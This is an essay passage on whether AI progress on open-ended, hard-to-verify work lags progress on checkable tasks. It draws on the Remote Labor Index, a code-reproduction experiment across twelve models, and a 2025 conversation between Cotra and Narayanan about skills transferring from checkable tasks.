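The best argument that the gap is closing is the rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, since people judged that work against a professional's. A smaller experiment shows why such progress can be easy to miss. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models from a three-year period the same piece of research to reproduce. Success seemed to appear suddenly, but a finer measure showed steady improvement that had begun years earlier. The first models were so far from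 a correct result that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked impossible to verify. This fits Simon's point that whether a problem is well structured depends partly on the solver. However, one task is little evidence about open-ended work in general, and a reproduction can be compared with an original result, while a new design cannot.

The two sides may also be measuring different things. Suppose success on checkable tasks rises from 60% to 95% while success on open-ended ones rises from 10% to 40%. The gap has grown from 50 to 55 percentage points, but success on open-ended tasks has quadrupled and their failure rate has fallen by a third. Kapoor and his co-authors could call this a growing chasm, while an employer could reasonably call it rapid progress on the work that used to need people. The rejected papers and the freelance projects are also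 different kinds of work, because a client's brief specifies much more than an instruction to discover something new.

Progress on tasks without a checkable answer depends heavily on whether skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to them. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked what would follow if training on games, code and simulations made models much better at learning in areas where data are hard to collect. Narayanan agreed that this was the right thing to watch for. Otherwise, he expected, models would have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which would limit the speed of progress. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games is a sign of better learning, but those games have exact winning conditions. Stronger evidence would be a model that trained only on checkable tasks and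 then improved at work such as making Epoch's graphics, which employees judge partly by qualities they recognise but have never fully written down.
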